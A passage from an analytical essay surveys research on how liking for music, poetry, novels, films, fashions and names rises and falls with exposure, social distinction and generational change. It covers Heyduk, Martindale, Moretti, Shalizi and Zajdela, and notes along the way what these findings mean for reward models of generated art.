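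Some works may be too demanding for repetition to increase liking much. In *Emptying rooms*, Chmiel and Schubert note that in the few studies of extreme music, ratings tended to stay near the minimum on later hearings. The formula gives a similar result. For a work that starts at a = 12, three hearings raise liking only from −0.50 to −0.47. At that stage, listeners' ratings can't show whether they would eventually come to like the work.

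### Sixteen more hearings

To test the model, Heyduk composed four half-minute piano pieces. The simplest used two chords, always on the beat, and the most complex used 12, with a different syncopation in each hand. After hearing each piece twice, 120 students rated how much they liked it. On average, they preferred the second most complex piece. As complexity rose, 85 students' ratings either rose to a single peak and then fell, or moved steadily in one direction. About 43 students would be expected to show one of these patterns by chance.

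Each student then heard one of the pieces 16 more times, with about 15 seconds between hearings, and rated it after each one. Heyduk used the first ratings to estimate what level of complexity each student preferred, and from that predicted whether the student's liking would rise, at least for a while, or only fall. Liking did not change for 20 students and followed no simple pattern for 12. The predictions were right for 55 of the other 88. Liking rose for 15 of the 37 students with a predicted rise and 11 of the 51 with a predicted decline.

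The difference is in the right direction, but it is weak support. It passed the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, and predicting a decline for all 88 students would have been right 62 times. The results were no better for mere exposure, since only 21 students liked their piece steadily more. Zajonc argued in its defence that people temporarily tire of anything they meet repeatedly in one sitting. Heyduk replied that this can't explain why steady declines were more common among students who preferred something more complex than the piece they heard. But temporary tiring could well explain why most of the students' ratings fell.

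### Pictures, sounds and a month of listening

*A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) combined 268 estimated curves from 81 articles. Overall, liking rose with exposure along a curve that bent downwards, consistent with an inverted U. This pattern held for all types of visual stimuli but not for sounds. It appeared when each exposure lasted less than ten seconds or more than a minute, and when people gave their ratings after all the exposures. It also appeared whether people met one item repeatedly or several mixed together. It is hard to see why exposures of intermediate length should differ, and Montoya and colleagues conclude that existing models do not adequately explain their findings.

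Zajonc found that liking rises with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Plotted against the raw number of exposures, that curve bends downward because liking rises more and more slowly, but it never falls. So here, as in the melody studies, a downward bend does not by itself show that liking eventually falls.

The result for sounds is surprising, because Chmiel and Schubert judged most studies of music preference compatible with at least part of an inverted-U. One reason may be that researchers rarely repeated the music enough. Szpunar and colleagues counted about 20 studies of repeated music over the previous hundred years, and only two of them used more than 20 presentations.

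Madison and Schiölde had 15 participants listen to 40 instrumental excerpts 28 times each, roughly once a day for four weeks. Each excerpt lasted about a minute. The researchers chose ten at each of four levels of complexity, based on ratings by eight musicians. Participants rated how much they liked the excerpts on the first, 10th, 19th and 28th hearings. Liking kept rising at every level, although the optimal-complexity model predicts that it will fall for the simplest music. Four participants liked some excerpts slightly less by the later hearings, almost always the simpler ones. The largest drop was about one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and none of the drops was statistically reliable.

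With only 15 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between simple and complex music. The participants were also unusually keen. A researcher recruited them through musical acquaintances, and they agreed to about 40 minutes of assigned listening a day. The excerpts they liked least at first gained the most, which may be partly because extreme ratings tend to move back towards the average. Even so, a larger study supports the same conclusion. In Chmiel and Schubert's test of unusualness, 94 people heard each of five pieces ten times over three weeks, and liking rose steadily with familiarity.

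### Attention and rest

Szpunar and colleagues found that people tired of repeated music when they listened closely, but not when they were distracted. They played 15-second excerpts from orchestral recordings to 40 students, repeating some twice, some eight times and some 32 times. Half the students had to identify the lead instrument each time, which made them listen closely. The others heard the music quietly in one ear while they picked out words from a story in the other. Among the attentive listeners, liking peaked at 4.65 out of seven after eight hearings, and after 32 it fell back to about the same level as for excerpts they had never heard. Among the distracted listeners, liking was still rising after 32 hearings.

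Listeners tired less of musically poorer material. In another experiment, attentive listeners heard short sequences of piano notes that belonged to no ordinary scale, and their liking hardly changed over 64 hearings. When similar sequences were played on six different instruments, liking rose a little, peaked early and then fell slightly. This seems to conflict with the idea that people tire of simple things first, though a dull sequence may have little appeal to lose. Szpunar and colleagues suggest that liking may have to rise a good deal before it can fall much, and that listeners get bored when they have nothing left to learn from a piece.

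| Study | Hearings | Time between hearings | Attention | Change in liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heyduk | 18 | Seconds | Close | Mostly fell |
| Szpunar and colleagues, attentive group | Up to 32 | Within one session | Close | Rose, then fell |
| Szpunar and colleagues, distracted group | Up to 32 | Within one session | Slight | Rose |
| Madison and Schiölde | 28 | About a day | Mostly slight | Rose |

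Attention matters, because both of Szpunar's groups heard the same music equally often in a single session. The effect of rest is harder to isolate, because Madison and Schiölde's participants had a day between hearings but also mostly listened while driving, cleaning, eating or working. Research on habituation suggests that rest helps, since frequent repetition speeds up the decline in response and a break at least partly reverses it. An experiment with attentive listeners and day-long gaps could separate the effects of rest and attention. For now, liking seems most likely to fall when people pay close attention to something rich and encounter it many times with little rest, and least likely to fall for background music that they hear once a day.

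Recovery after a break also reveals a weakness in the optimal-complexity model, which uses one number, a, for two changes that probably last for different lengths of time. A listener who has learned how a difficult piece goes may remember it for months, while boredom with an overplayed one can lift after a short rest. If a break raised a again, a difficult piece that someone had grown to love would become unpleasant whenever they stopped listening to it. The two-factor model, which Berlyne and D. J. Stang proposed in the 1970s, keeps the changes separate. Liking rises as people become less wary of something new, while growing boredom lowers it. With a day between hearings, boredom could fade while the benefit of familiarity remained, which would produce the steady rise that Madison and Schiölde observed.

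### One work and a whole style

Nearly all these experiments repeat the same item, but a generator usually makes a new picture or song for each request. People who tire of one poster can still like the next, because it will be different, unless they have tired of the whole style. For a reward model, the important question is how much exposure to one work changes people's liking for similar works.

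*Habituation as optimal filtering* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which habituation to one stimulus spreads to similar ones. The link between two stimuli weakens exponentially as they become less alike. This spread follows directly from one of the model's assumptions, so the model doesn't prove that it happens, but experiments do show that habituation is only partly specific to one stimulus.

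A similar rule shows how viewers could tire of a style even if they never saw the same work twice. In this example, one viewing of a poster lowers its own a by 1 and lowers the a of another poster at distance d by e^(−d). At d = 3, each poster viewed lowers a new poster's a by about 0.05. After 20 posters the total reduction is 1, the same as if the viewer had already seen the new poster once. After 60 it is 3, and a new poster that would have scored 0.55 with a newcomer scores 0.11. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out recovery between viewings, which would slow the decline and might prevent it.

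The same spread could help a difficult style, because early works would prepare people for later ones. In Madison and Schiölde's study, the best predictor of liking was how much a participant already listened to similar music. It had more weight than the number of hearings, and much more than complexity (standardised weights of 0.55, 0.46 and 0.23). People mostly listen to what they like, so liking must cause some of the familiarity. An experiment can avoid this problem by using music that is new to everyone. PsyPost's *Psychological and neurobiological foundations of musical pleasure illuminated by new research* describes a study by Psyche Loui and colleagues in which Chinese and American listeners heard music unfamiliar to both cultures. Exposure affected the two groups similarly, and Loui concludes that people can learn to like new music whatever culture they come from.

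Evidence that people tire of a whole category of art in one sitting is weaker. Museum visitors become less engaged with each object as a visit goes on, and *The power of something new* tested whether habituation was the cause, with 31 people in a preliminary study and 73 in the main one. Some participants saw artworks grouped by category, and others saw the categories mixed together. If people were habituating to each category, those who saw grouped works should have looked longer when a new category began. The paper found no evidence that habituation caused the decline, and introducing novelty had mixed effects. General fatigue could shorten viewing times whatever the category. The paper also measured engagement by viewing time, which may be a poor measure of liking, and one session is a short time to tire of a style that people normally meet over months or years.

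## How styles and genres wear out

Laboratory studies can't follow a public for decades, so researchers studying how whole styles lose their appeal have mostly examined the works themselves. The psychologist Colin Martindale went furthest. In *Aesthetic Evolution* (1986), he argued that habituation drives most of the history of poetry, painting and music, and he extended the argument in *The Clockwork Muse* (1990). Some of his evidence is good, but it supports much less than he claimed.

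### Why artists have to outdo each other

Martindale builds on Berlyne's theory that people like a moderate amount of arousal potential. Repetition reduces arousal potential, so if a series of poets kept writing much the same poem, readers would like each one less than the last. To keep readers interested, later poets have to give their poems more arousal potential than earlier poets did.

They could try to do this through size, loudness or weightier subjects, but a painting can only get so big, and when every painter already paints the crucifixion, there is no weightier subject. Novelty, complexity and incongruity have more room to grow, so Martindale expects artists to rely on them in the end. Artists have other aims too, he argues, but those vary in no consistent direction, while the pressure for novelty is always in the same direction.

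Suppose readers like poems best at a = 3, and living with one generation's poems lowers the a of similar poems by 1. The next generation then has to write poems that a newcomer would experience as a = 4, and the generation after that, a = 5. On the earlier curve H(a), a first-generation reader's liking for the a = 5 poems would be only 0.20, compared with 0.55 for the poems of their own day. A reward model trained on that reader's choices would score the later poems low.

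To explain where the novelty comes from, Martindale borrows a two-stage account of creativity from the psychoanalyst Ernst Kris. Artists first let their thoughts wander by loose association, as in dreams, and come across new combinations of ideas. Martindale calls this kind of thinking "primary process". They then work the material into a form that the current style allows. An artist who needs more novelty can either let their thoughts wander further or relax the style's rules. Relaxing the rules is more drastic, so artists let their thoughts wander further first, and a style's images become stranger and more dreamlike as it ages.

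Eventually it becomes easier to change the rules. One way is to allow new subjects. Once poets had said all they could about great men, Wordsworth could write about a leech gatherer, and even obvious comparisons were fresh. Another way is to drop a restriction. Nineteenth-century French poets used "like" only for things that resembled each other in some way. French poets gave up this rule around 1900, so Paul Éluard could write that the earth is blue like an orange. People readily associate blue with orange, so he didn't have to search deeply for the image. Dreamlike content therefore falls when a new style begins and rises again as artists use up the easy combinations.

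### How a style ends

Martindale considers three explanations for why artists abandon a style. Each makes a different prediction about the style's last works.

| Explanation | Why artists leave | Dreamlike content in late works | Arousal potential in late works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effort | A new style takes less effort | Still rising | Still rising |
| Exhaustion | No usable combinations remain | Levels off | Falls, or rises too slowly |
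| Evolutionary trap | Searching further stops producing novelty | Still rising | Levels off or falls |

The weakness of the least-effort explanation is that the founders of a new style have usually not worked in the old one, so they couldn't know how difficult it had become. But they could see that its latest works were failing, as the other two explanations suppose. The trap arises because very dreamlike thought is simpler as well as looser, which leaves fewer ideas to combine. Martindale's study of seventeenth-century English metaphysical poetry favoured this explanation.

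He suggests that peak shift, a preference for exaggerated versions of whatever brought a reward, helps to keep change gradual. An animal rewarded for responding to a 200 Hz tone but not to a 100 Hz tone may later respond most to a tone of about 220 Hz, which is further from the unrewarded one. Similarly, an audience that likes bright paintings and dislikes pale ones should come to prefer paintings slightly brighter than those it already likes. Peak shift doesn't determine the direction of change, because an audience that began by liking pale paintings would move towards paler ones. A reward model trained to prefer bright paintings to pale ones could produce a similar effect without any boredom, if its scores kept rising for paintings brighter than any the labellers saw.

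If people tire of styles through exposure, styles they see more often should change faster. Martindale predicts that living-room furniture will change faster than bedroom furniture, and everyday dress faster than formal dress. Berlyne noted that Egyptian art changed extremely slowly. Martindale replies that much Egyptian painting was sealed in tombs, so people didn't see it and couldn't tire of it. On this reasoning, a generator that showed people much more of a style would shorten the time that style lasted.

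Critics since Wundt have objected that the theory can't explain how boredom passes from one generation to the next, because people new to a style can't already be tired of it. Martindale replies that audiences change gradually. Nearly everyone who read French poetry on 1 January 1650 was still reading it on 2 January, and the few newcomers had to catch up with the others or go along with them.

This reply is incomplete. Suppose that 3% of an audience leaves each year and is replaced by people who have never encountered the style. Average exposure rises to about 32 years' worth and then levels off, because the newcomers' lack of exposure offsets the extra year everyone else gains. Such an audience could tire of a style, but boredom from 1650 couldn't last until 1750 unless newcomers caught up by reading old work. Poets probably do, since they study their predecessors, but many ordinary readers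 may not. If newcomers don't catch up, a style could return once the people who tired of it had gone.

### 109 British poets

Martindale's largest literary test covered British poets born between 1490 and 1949. He divided these years into 23 periods of 20 years and ranked the poets born in each by how many pages they had in the relevant Oxford anthology. He took the top two from each of the first two periods and the top five from each of the remaining 21. For each poet, he sampled the first eight lines of 50 random pages from a complete edition, about 3,000 words in total.

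Computer programs then measured arousal potential and dreamlike content. As a proxy for arousal potential, Martindale used an index of variability that combined seven measures, including the share of words that appeared only once, average word length, and how much the length of phrases varied. For dreamlike content, he used a dictionary of 3,647 words in 43 categories. A poet scored higher for using words linked to sensations, drives and dreamlike thought, and lower for using words linked to abstract, logical thought. Other studies gave this measure some support. For example, people's stories scored higher when they had taken marijuana than when they had taken a placebo.

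The theory predicts that variability will rise steadily, and that dreamlike content will go up and down, falling when new styles begin. Variability did rise steadily, and Martindale's statistics imply that a straight line accounts for about 88% of the differences between periods. The rise continued even among the neoclassical poets, who professed to value order. Their phrase lengths became more regular, but they used longer words and more words that appeared only once.

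The results for dreamlike content are weaker. It too rose over the centuries, and a straight line accounts for about 71% of the differences between periods. The remaining ups and downs only just passed the usual test of significance (p < 0.05). Martindale found a cycle of about four periods, or 80 years, and reports that dreamlike content tended to fall at the start of the Tudor, Jacobean, neoclassical, Romantic, post-Romantic and modernist styles. If D is how far a period lies above or below the long-term trend, his best formula is

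D(now) = −0.48 · D(two periods earlier)

so a period with unusually dreamlike poetry tends to have unusually sober poetry two periods later. The formula explains 27% of the variation.

Martindale also checked whether English in general had changed. He applied the same two measures to the *Annual Register*, a yearly account of world events, from 1770 to 1970, and found no trend in either. This control is useful but covers less than half the period in which the poets wrote. The rise in variability in poetry also did not speed up in recent times, which he had thought might happen if poets had come to write more for each other. He suggests that poets may have become less isolated from society than people suppose.

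He found similar patterns in other arts. Ratings of Italian paintings from the fourteenth to the eighteenth century, made by 51 people without artistic training, showed arousal potential rising over time, though the result was only just significant. In a study of 252 themes from classical music, arousal potential rose steadily in Britain and Germany and almost steadily in France, but in Italy it rose and then fell.

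### Noise, society and simpler art

The statistician Cosma Shalizi attacked Martindale's methods in a scathing blog post. Shalizi (2010), in *In which Dunning-Krueger meets Slutsky-Yule, and they make music together*, re-examined the 1990 book's analysis of Beethoven, which reported a cycle in dreamlike content between 1795 and 1826. Martindale had first smoothed the data by averaging each year with a neighbouring one. Neighbouring averages then share a year, so they are correlated even if the original numbers are random. In a long series of smoothed random numbers, the best prediction from the two previous values is

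next value = 0.67 · (last value) − 0.33 · (value before last)

which looks like a cycle, because a high value pulls the series down two steps later. Martindale's weights for Beethoven were 0.58 and −0.55. Shalizi put random numbers through the whole procedure and got 0.63 and −0.51 in one run. Martindale's formula explained 50% of the variation in Beethoven's music. Over 1,000 runs with random numbers, the median was 43%, and 28% of the runs did better than Martindale's.

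This removes the evidence for the Beethoven cycle. Shalizi considers the rest of the book just as bad, but the post reworks only this analysis. The study of poets did not average neighbouring periods, so it doesn't have the same fault, but its cycle has another weakness. Martindale's formulas use different past values for different arts: the value two periods back for poetry, the values one and three periods back for Italian painting, and all of the last five for French music. With that much choice, a researcher has a good chance of finding some formula that fits 20 or so numbers.

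The rise in variability doesn't depend on any of these formulas, but it has other possible causes, and nobody measured whether readers were bored. The language may have changed before the control begins in 1770. Anthologists may also give more space to poets who sounded new, which would make the sample overstate how much poets in general sought novelty.

Martindale gives social causes a minor role. He compares his theory to Newton's account of objects falling in a vacuum. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Clockwork Muse* quotes him as saying, "Painters really paint for each other." He fairly objects to explaining art as a reflection of its age, since critics often infer the spirit of the Gothic age from its cathedrals and then use that spirit to explain the cathedrals. But he needs social causes to explain exceptions to his own theory. He attributes the decline in Italian music to popular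 opera, which brought in a much wider audience. He also accepts that social chaos, political control or a shortage of talented artists can lower arousal potential.

Women's clothing has become simpler over several centuries. Martindale argues that its total arousal potential hasn't fallen, because simpler clothes reveal more of the wearer and women now own more clothes. Researchers can explain away almost any decline in this way unless they decide beforehand what to count.

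Two historical cases that Shalizi quotes show how much institutions matter. Marshall Hodgson, a historian of Islam, described how critics from the late ninth century held Arabic poets to old forms while demanding novelty, so poets turned to more far-fetched similes and more obscure allusions. Al-Mutanabbi, in the tenth century, took this about as far as it could go, and his successors often sounded strained or absurd. This closely matches the first half of Martindale's cycle, but the second half didn't follow because the critics would not let poets loosen the rules.

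The other case is Chinese painting. The historian Joseph Levenson thought it had used up its possibilities well before the middle of the Qing dynasty, but painters went on as before. In 1692 Wang Hui was happy to write on a landscape that it was a copy of a copy of a much older work. Levenson concluded that an art form is exhausted when its practitioners think it is, and that outside circumstances determine when they think so.

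Kozbelt (2021), in *The Aesthetic Legacy of Evolution*, is much more sympathetic to Martindale and wants researchers to retest the theory with far larger datasets. But Kozbelt's statement that arousal potential "always increases over time" goes too far, given the Italian themes. The steady rise in the variability of British poetry is fairly solid. The pressure towards stranger combinations within fixed rules is plausible, and Shalizi also expects such a mechanism to operate in some situations. The regular cycles are doubtful, and habituation alone can't predict when artists will abandon a style. A developer therefore couldn't keep a reward model up to date just by raising its preferred level of complexity each year.

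### Genres that disappear together

Martindale found that different arts generally went through their cycles at different times, which suggested to him that each tradition changes largely by itself. In *Graphs, Maps, Trees* (2003), however, the literary historian Franco Moretti found that many genres of British novels changed together. He took the dates of 44 genres between 1740 and 1900 from more than a hundred earlier studies. More than two-thirds of the genres began in six bursts that together covered about 30 years. The genres also tended to disappear in groups, and about two-thirds lasted between 23 and 35 years.

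The leading genres seemed to replace one another. Novels in letters dominated from 1760 to 1790, Gothic novels until 1815, and historical novels until the 1840s. Each genre took off only as the previous one declined. *The Castle of Otranto*, an early Gothic novel, appeared in 1764, but few others followed until about 1790.

The Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky, much like Martindale, thought that literary forms lose their effect as readers come to recognise them automatically. Moretti thinks this might explain why one genre dies, but that half a dozen unrelated genres are unlikely to wear out at the same time by coincidence. He argues that their readers must have disappeared together, as one generation replaced another.

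On this explanation, a style can go out of fashion even if nobody tires of it. Older readers could keep liking the same novels until they died, while younger readers wanted something else. Even a reward model that accounted for each person's exposure history would need labels from the new generation.

Moretti is not satisfied with this explanation. People are born every year, so it isn't clear why readers should change in batches. An upheaval such as 1968 can bind people of similar age together, but upheavals don't arrive every 25 years. One possible answer is that a single upheaval starts the pattern. The generation it forms dominates culture for 20 or 30 years, then makes room for another as it ages. But Moretti ends the discussion with "Clearly, we must do better."

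Some of the evidence also points to other causes. Several genres lasted only about ten years. Most of these were political, such as the novels that argued for or against the ideas of the French Revolution, and Moretti thinks they lost their readers when the issue passed. He also accepts a suggestion from Brazilian literary historians that genres turn over faster and less evenly in countries that import most of their novels. Readers age at the same rate everywhere, so the supply of books must matter too.

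Shalizi (2006), in *Graphs, Trees, Materialism, Fishing*, tested whether chance could explain Moretti's clusters. He assumed that every year had the same 29% chance of producing a new genre, whatever had happened before. In a million simulated histories, only about 0.4% were as improbable as Moretti's. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but Shalizi notes that the clusters could come from the historians who dated the genres, who may have studied some periods more closely or favoured certain dates.

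In *Toward a Demography of Literary Forms*, Riddell finds further evidence that the dates fall too neatly on years such as the end of a decade. He proposes dating a genre by the years in which about 90% of its novels appeared, and tries this on the "silver fork" novel and the Newgate novel. He also suggests another cause for the clusters. Writers, readers and publishers may be able to support only so many genres at once, so new ones have to wait until old ones disappear. This limit would explain why new genres appear as old ones end, even without a change of generation, but it wouldn't by itself explain why genres last 25 to 30 years.

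In *Simulating the Cultural Evolution of Literary Genres*, Sack, Wu and Zusman built a computer model in which books that attract readers survive and get copied, with variations. Moretti had argued that a growing public made British novels more varied. In the model, a growing public sometimes made books less varied, depending on whether the new readers shared the tastes of existing ones. Genres also tended to form around readers with conformist tastes, because those readers were more predictable. The model shows what could happen, but Sack and colleagues had not yet fitted it to real books.

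### Genres that last

Other evidence suggests that some genres last far longer than a generation. *The Life Cycles of Genres* (Underwood, 2016) models the similarity of texts in groups of books that particular readers had treated as a genre. This method can test whether genres displace each other at regular intervals. Underwood's later book *Distant Horizons* covers detective fiction, science fiction and the Gothic, using lists of titles from scholars, library cataloguers and nineteenth-century reviewers. Crescini's *Review of Distant Horizons* reports that Underwood had expected "a story of gradual consolidation". Underwood instead found that detective fiction stays coherent over a long period.

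French fiction offers a similar example. In *Modeling the Construction of a Literary Archetype*, Barré, Seminck and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise detectives from the way novels present them. A single model could recognise the type across 150 years, from Monsieur Lecoq in 1866 to Commissaire Adamsberg in 2017. Over that time, the detective moved from a secondary role to the centre of the story.

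These findings conflict with Moretti's less than they seem to, because his genres are narrower. He counts Newgate novels, sensation novels and mysteries separately, whereas other scholars group Newgate novels with Agatha Christie as crime fiction. A broad genre can last while narrower ones come and go inside it. Detective stories may be especially durable because each one needs a new puzzle, which gives readers something fresh within a familiar form. If a program can recognise detective fiction from different centuries, the books have something in common, but people may still like them less than they used to.

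Some of the preferences a reward model learns could therefore go out of date much sooner than others. A liking for detective stories might outlast several generations of readers, while a liking for one kind of detective or one way of telling the story might fade in a few years.

### Novelty and revenue in film

Film provides a more direct test of whether audiences reward novelty. Sreenivasan (2013), in *Quantitative analysis of the evolution of novelty in cinema through crowdsourced keywords*, used keywords that visitors to the Internet Movie Database had attached to American films, such as "murder" and "coffee-shop". The study measured how rare each film's keywords were among that film and all earlier ones:

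novelty = average of −log(share of films with the keyword) / log(number of films)

Suppose a film is the 1,000th in the database and has three keywords. One appears in 100 films, another in 10, and the third only in the new film. Their scores are 0.33, 0.67 and 1, so the film's novelty is 0.67. A second score does the same for pairs of keywords, to measure how unusual a film's combinations are.

Between 1929 and 1998, films' novelty scores were most often between 0.53 and 0.63 for single keywords and between 0.87 and 0.93 for pairs of keywords. The higher scores for pairs fit the idea that artists mainly recombine familiar material, but pairs would score higher anyway, because two keywords can't appear together more often than either appears alone.

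Novelty did not climb steadily, although Martindale's theory predicts that it should. The median fell slightly between 1929 and 1945, and Sreenivasan attributes this to block booking, a commercial practice that virtually guaranteed that cinemas would show any film from a major studio. Novelty rose in the 1960s, when the studio system had broken up and television was competing for audiences. It jumped for action films at about the time the James Bond series began. But overall, the range of scores changed little from decade to decade.

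Sreenivasan then compared novelty with inflation-adjusted revenue for films that cost at least a million dollars, drawn from the 1,680 with known budgets and revenues. Because audiences mostly compare a film with recent ones, this comparison measured novelty only against films from the previous six months. Average revenue rose with single-keyword novelty up to a score of about 0.8 and then fell, much like Berlyne's inverted-U. But few films scored above 0.8, so the fall is uncertain, and when novelty was measured with pairs of keywords, revenue rose without falling.

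Novelty and revenue were clearly but weakly related. Sreenivasan measured the link as mutual information, which captures relationships of any shape, and found a value of 0.0177. If this is in the usual natural-log units, it is about what a correlation of 0.19 would produce. None of 50,000 shuffles of the revenues among the films produced as strong a link.

Success may also have affected the novelty scores. Visitors add the keywords, and the longest lists mostly belong to popular films. If longer lists include rarer details, a film's success will make it look more novel. Revenue is also a rough measure of how much people liked a film, since they buy tickets before seeing it.

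## Why fashions rise, fall and return

People can give up a style without being bored by it. Someone may stop wearing a coat they still like because their boss has bought the same one. People judge each other by their clothes, their music and their children's names, and a choice makes a different impression once many others have made it. In the earlier notation r(x, h, t), a work's appeal can change with the date t even if the work x and the person's exposure history h stay the same.

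### Fitting in and standing out

In the classic account, *Fashion* (1904), the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that people want both to imitate others and to set themselves apart, and that fashion lets them do both. Following a fashion unites people with their own class and separates them from the class below. Once the lower classes copy it, it no longer sets the upper classes apart, so they turn to something new.

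Simmel thought fashion needs people to want both to fit in and to stand out. He reports that men in Florence around 1390 had no ruling fashion because each dressed in his own way. Venetian nobles also had no fashion, because the law made them all wear black so that the lower classes wouldn't notice how few nobles there were. He also expected fashions to change faster as wealth increased, since poorer people could then copy richer ones sooner.

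These are anecdotes, but they illustrate a mechanism that doesn't depend on what the clothes look like. Simmel argued that usefulness can't explain why wide trousers replace narrow ones. If he was right, a reward model that takes only the trousers as input can't predict when people will stop liking them. He also argued that old styles return because, once people have partly forgotten them, they look different from the current fashion again.

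Psychologists use the term optimal distinctiveness for the wish to belong to a group while remaining unique in some way. According to Scientific American's *The curious math that explains why fashion trends always come back around*, a new clothing style has to be different from existing ones to succeed, but not too different. This resembles Berlyne's inverted-U, but his theory concerns what a person has already encountered. Optimal distinctiveness also depends on what other people are wearing, so someone could reject a coat they had hardly worn.

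### Dresses since 1869

In March 2026, the mathematicians Emma Zajdela and Daniel Abrams and their colleagues presented evidence that fashions in women's dresses return about every 20 years. Northwestern University's *Bell-bottoms today, miniskirts tomorrow* describes how they assembled roughly 37,000 images of women's clothing from 1869 onwards, drawn from runway collections and from sewing patterns in the Commercial Pattern Archive at the University of Rhode Island. The researchers used their own software to measure the positions of the hemline, neckline and waistline on each dress so that they could track changes over time.

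Zajdela, Abrams and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which designers move away from a style that has become too common, but not so far that the clothes become unwearable. *Back in Fashion*, the summary of their conference talk, describes the model as a combination of optimal distinctiveness and a time delay. They adapted it from "bounded confidence" models of opinion, in which people are influenced only by views fairly close to their own. They report that it reproduces the observed trends well. The full paper was still in preparation when they gave the talk.

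The best-known changes in hemlines don't fit a 20-year cycle neatly. Northwestern's examples are the short flapper dresses of the 1920s, the longer styles of the 1950s and the miniskirts of the late 1960s. The two short fashions are about 40 years apart, which would be two cycles, with a smaller rise and fall in between. According to BBC Science Focus' *This (very weird) rule has been controlling fashion for 150 years*, skirts lengthened in the 1970s and then shortened again, which is closer to 20 years.

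The data also contain fewer cycles than one would expect from 150 years. A reader pointed out in the comments on Language Log's *Skirt length oscillations* that women's skirts were nearly always full length before 1900. The hemline pattern becomes less clear from the 1980s, which leaves about 80 years, or four cycles. Four is not many, and Shalizi's work on Beethoven showed how easily smoothed random numbers can look like a cycle. A stronger test would fit the model to dresses made before, for example, 1950 and check whether it predicts the later ones.

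Since the 1980s, designers have offered a wider range of dress lengths at once. Zajdela says that women once chose between short and long dresses, but can now choose very short, midi or floor-length ones. She and her colleagues take this as a sign that fashion has split into niches. Part of the change may come from the mix of images they studied. According to the Belarusian newspaper Nasha Niva, the sewing patterns date from 1869 to 2015 and the runway photographs from 1988 to 2023. Runway designers often want to attract attention, whereas people buy sewing patterns to make clothes they will wear. Adding runway photographs could therefore increase the variety even if ordinary dresses had not changed. The researchers could check this by repeating the analysis with the patterns alone.

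### Why a delay produces a cycle

A wish to be different doesn't produce a cycle by itself. *Sociological Cycles* (2023) models people who wear either blue or red and switch when they meet someone in the same colour. If they switch immediately, the population moves steadily towards an even split and stays there.

Adding a delay can change this. Suppose that 80% of new skirts are short, and that designers adjust their output every three years to avoid whichever length is too common. An even split would be 50%, so short skirts are 30 points too common. Designers who know this cut the share by 30 points, and the imbalance disappears. But if their information is three years old, they follow this rule:

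next share = current share − (share three years ago − 50)

| Year | Short skirts, no delay | Short skirts, three-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 50% | 20% |
| 12 | 50% | 20% |
| 15 | 50% | 50% |
| 18 | 50% | 80% |
| 21 | 50% | 80% |

By year 6 short and long skirts are equally common, and designers should stop cutting back on short ones. But they are still reacting to year 3, when 80% of skirts were short, so they continue until only 20% are. Later they overshoot in the other direction, and the pattern repeats every 18 years.

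The swings also depend on how strongly designers react. If designers corrected only half of the imbalance each time, the share would fall to about 43%, rise slightly above 50%, and soon settle down. If they corrected by more than the full imbalance, the swings would keep growing until something stopped them, such as customers refusing to wear the designs. The "not too different" part of Zajdela's model sets such a limit.

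If designers adjust continuously instead of every three years, a steady cycle lasts four times as long as their delay in finding out what everyone is wearing, so a 20-year cycle would need a delay of about five years. Scientific American suggests that faster production and social media could alter the 20-year cycle. Under this simple rule, a shorter delay would make the swings quicker but weaker, and they would die out if the delay were short enough. Hemlines may have lost their clear pattern partly because designers now find out sooner what people are wearing, though nobody has tested this.

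Fashions may also return because a new generation discovers them. Shawn Grain Carter, a professor of fashion business, told Scientific American that every 20 years brings a new generation of consumers "who long for yesteryear". Young people never wore the old style, so it feels new to them. If this is the main cause, young people should welcome a returning style more than people who wore it the first time. An explanation based on a delay among designers would not predict this difference.

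The likely source of the delay is easier to see with first names. In *You Name It*, Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) studied babies' names in Norway since 1880. Parents can't see what other parents are choosing that year. They mostly hear the names of friends and friends' children, given five to 40 years earlier, so they underestimate how common a name has become and keep using it after it is too popular.

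Some Norwegian names begin to regain popularity long after they decline. Kessler and colleagues attribute this to the custom of naming babies after dead relatives. They simulated parents influenced by names from the previous 20 years and from 80 to 110 years earlier. The simulated names rose, fell and started to return, but their peaks were flatter than those of real names.

### Turnover by chance

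Names can also become popular and fade when nobody is trying to fit in or stand out. In a random-copying model, each person copies the name chosen by someone picked at random, and occasionally someone invents a new one. Common names get copied more often only because more people have them. *Random copying in space* (2011) shows that the expected change in any name's share is zero, so the share rises or falls only by chance.

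Luck still produces regular turnover. *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models* (2011) examines a formula for how many new entries a chart will have each time someone updates it:

new entries = √μ · y

Here y is the length of the chart and μ is the share of choices that are inventions. If 1% of choices are inventions, a top 40 will have about four new entries per update, though the formula doesn't predict which ones. The formula is approximately right when everyone chooses again at each step, but not when only one person changes their choice at a time.

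The 2019 review *Computational Socioeconomics* reports that Hahn and Bentley could explain the distribution of common twentieth-century American baby names by random copying. But different processes can produce the same distribution. Kessler and colleagues found that Norwegian first names fit the random-copying distribution almost perfectly, yet individual names rose and fell smoothly, with only small yearly fluctuations. The shares of surnames, which children mostly inherit, stayed fairly steady apart from random fluctuations. Among about 1,000 first names over 120 years, the researchers found only five large, sudden jumps, three of them after royal births.

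Popes have left a much longer record. In *Quo nomine vis vocari?*, Lappo and Rosenberg (2026) analysed the names of all 265 popes, who used 81 different ones. They took the list as it stood after each pope from the 44th onwards and compared it with what random copying would produce. In 83 of the 222 comparisons the list was consistent with random copying, and in the other 139, popes had favoured common names more than chance would predict. The 222 results are not independent, because each list contains all the earlier ones.

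When Lappo and Rosenberg looked at 200-year periods separately, they found that popes between the eleventh and thirteenth centuries preferred rare names. From 1046 to 1144, 13 of the 17 popes were the second to use their name. These popes may have wanted to distance themselves from an earlier period dominated by Johns and Benedicts. Their preference looks like the push away from the recent past in Zajdela's model, but it faded without starting a regular cycle.

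### Fast rises and fast falls

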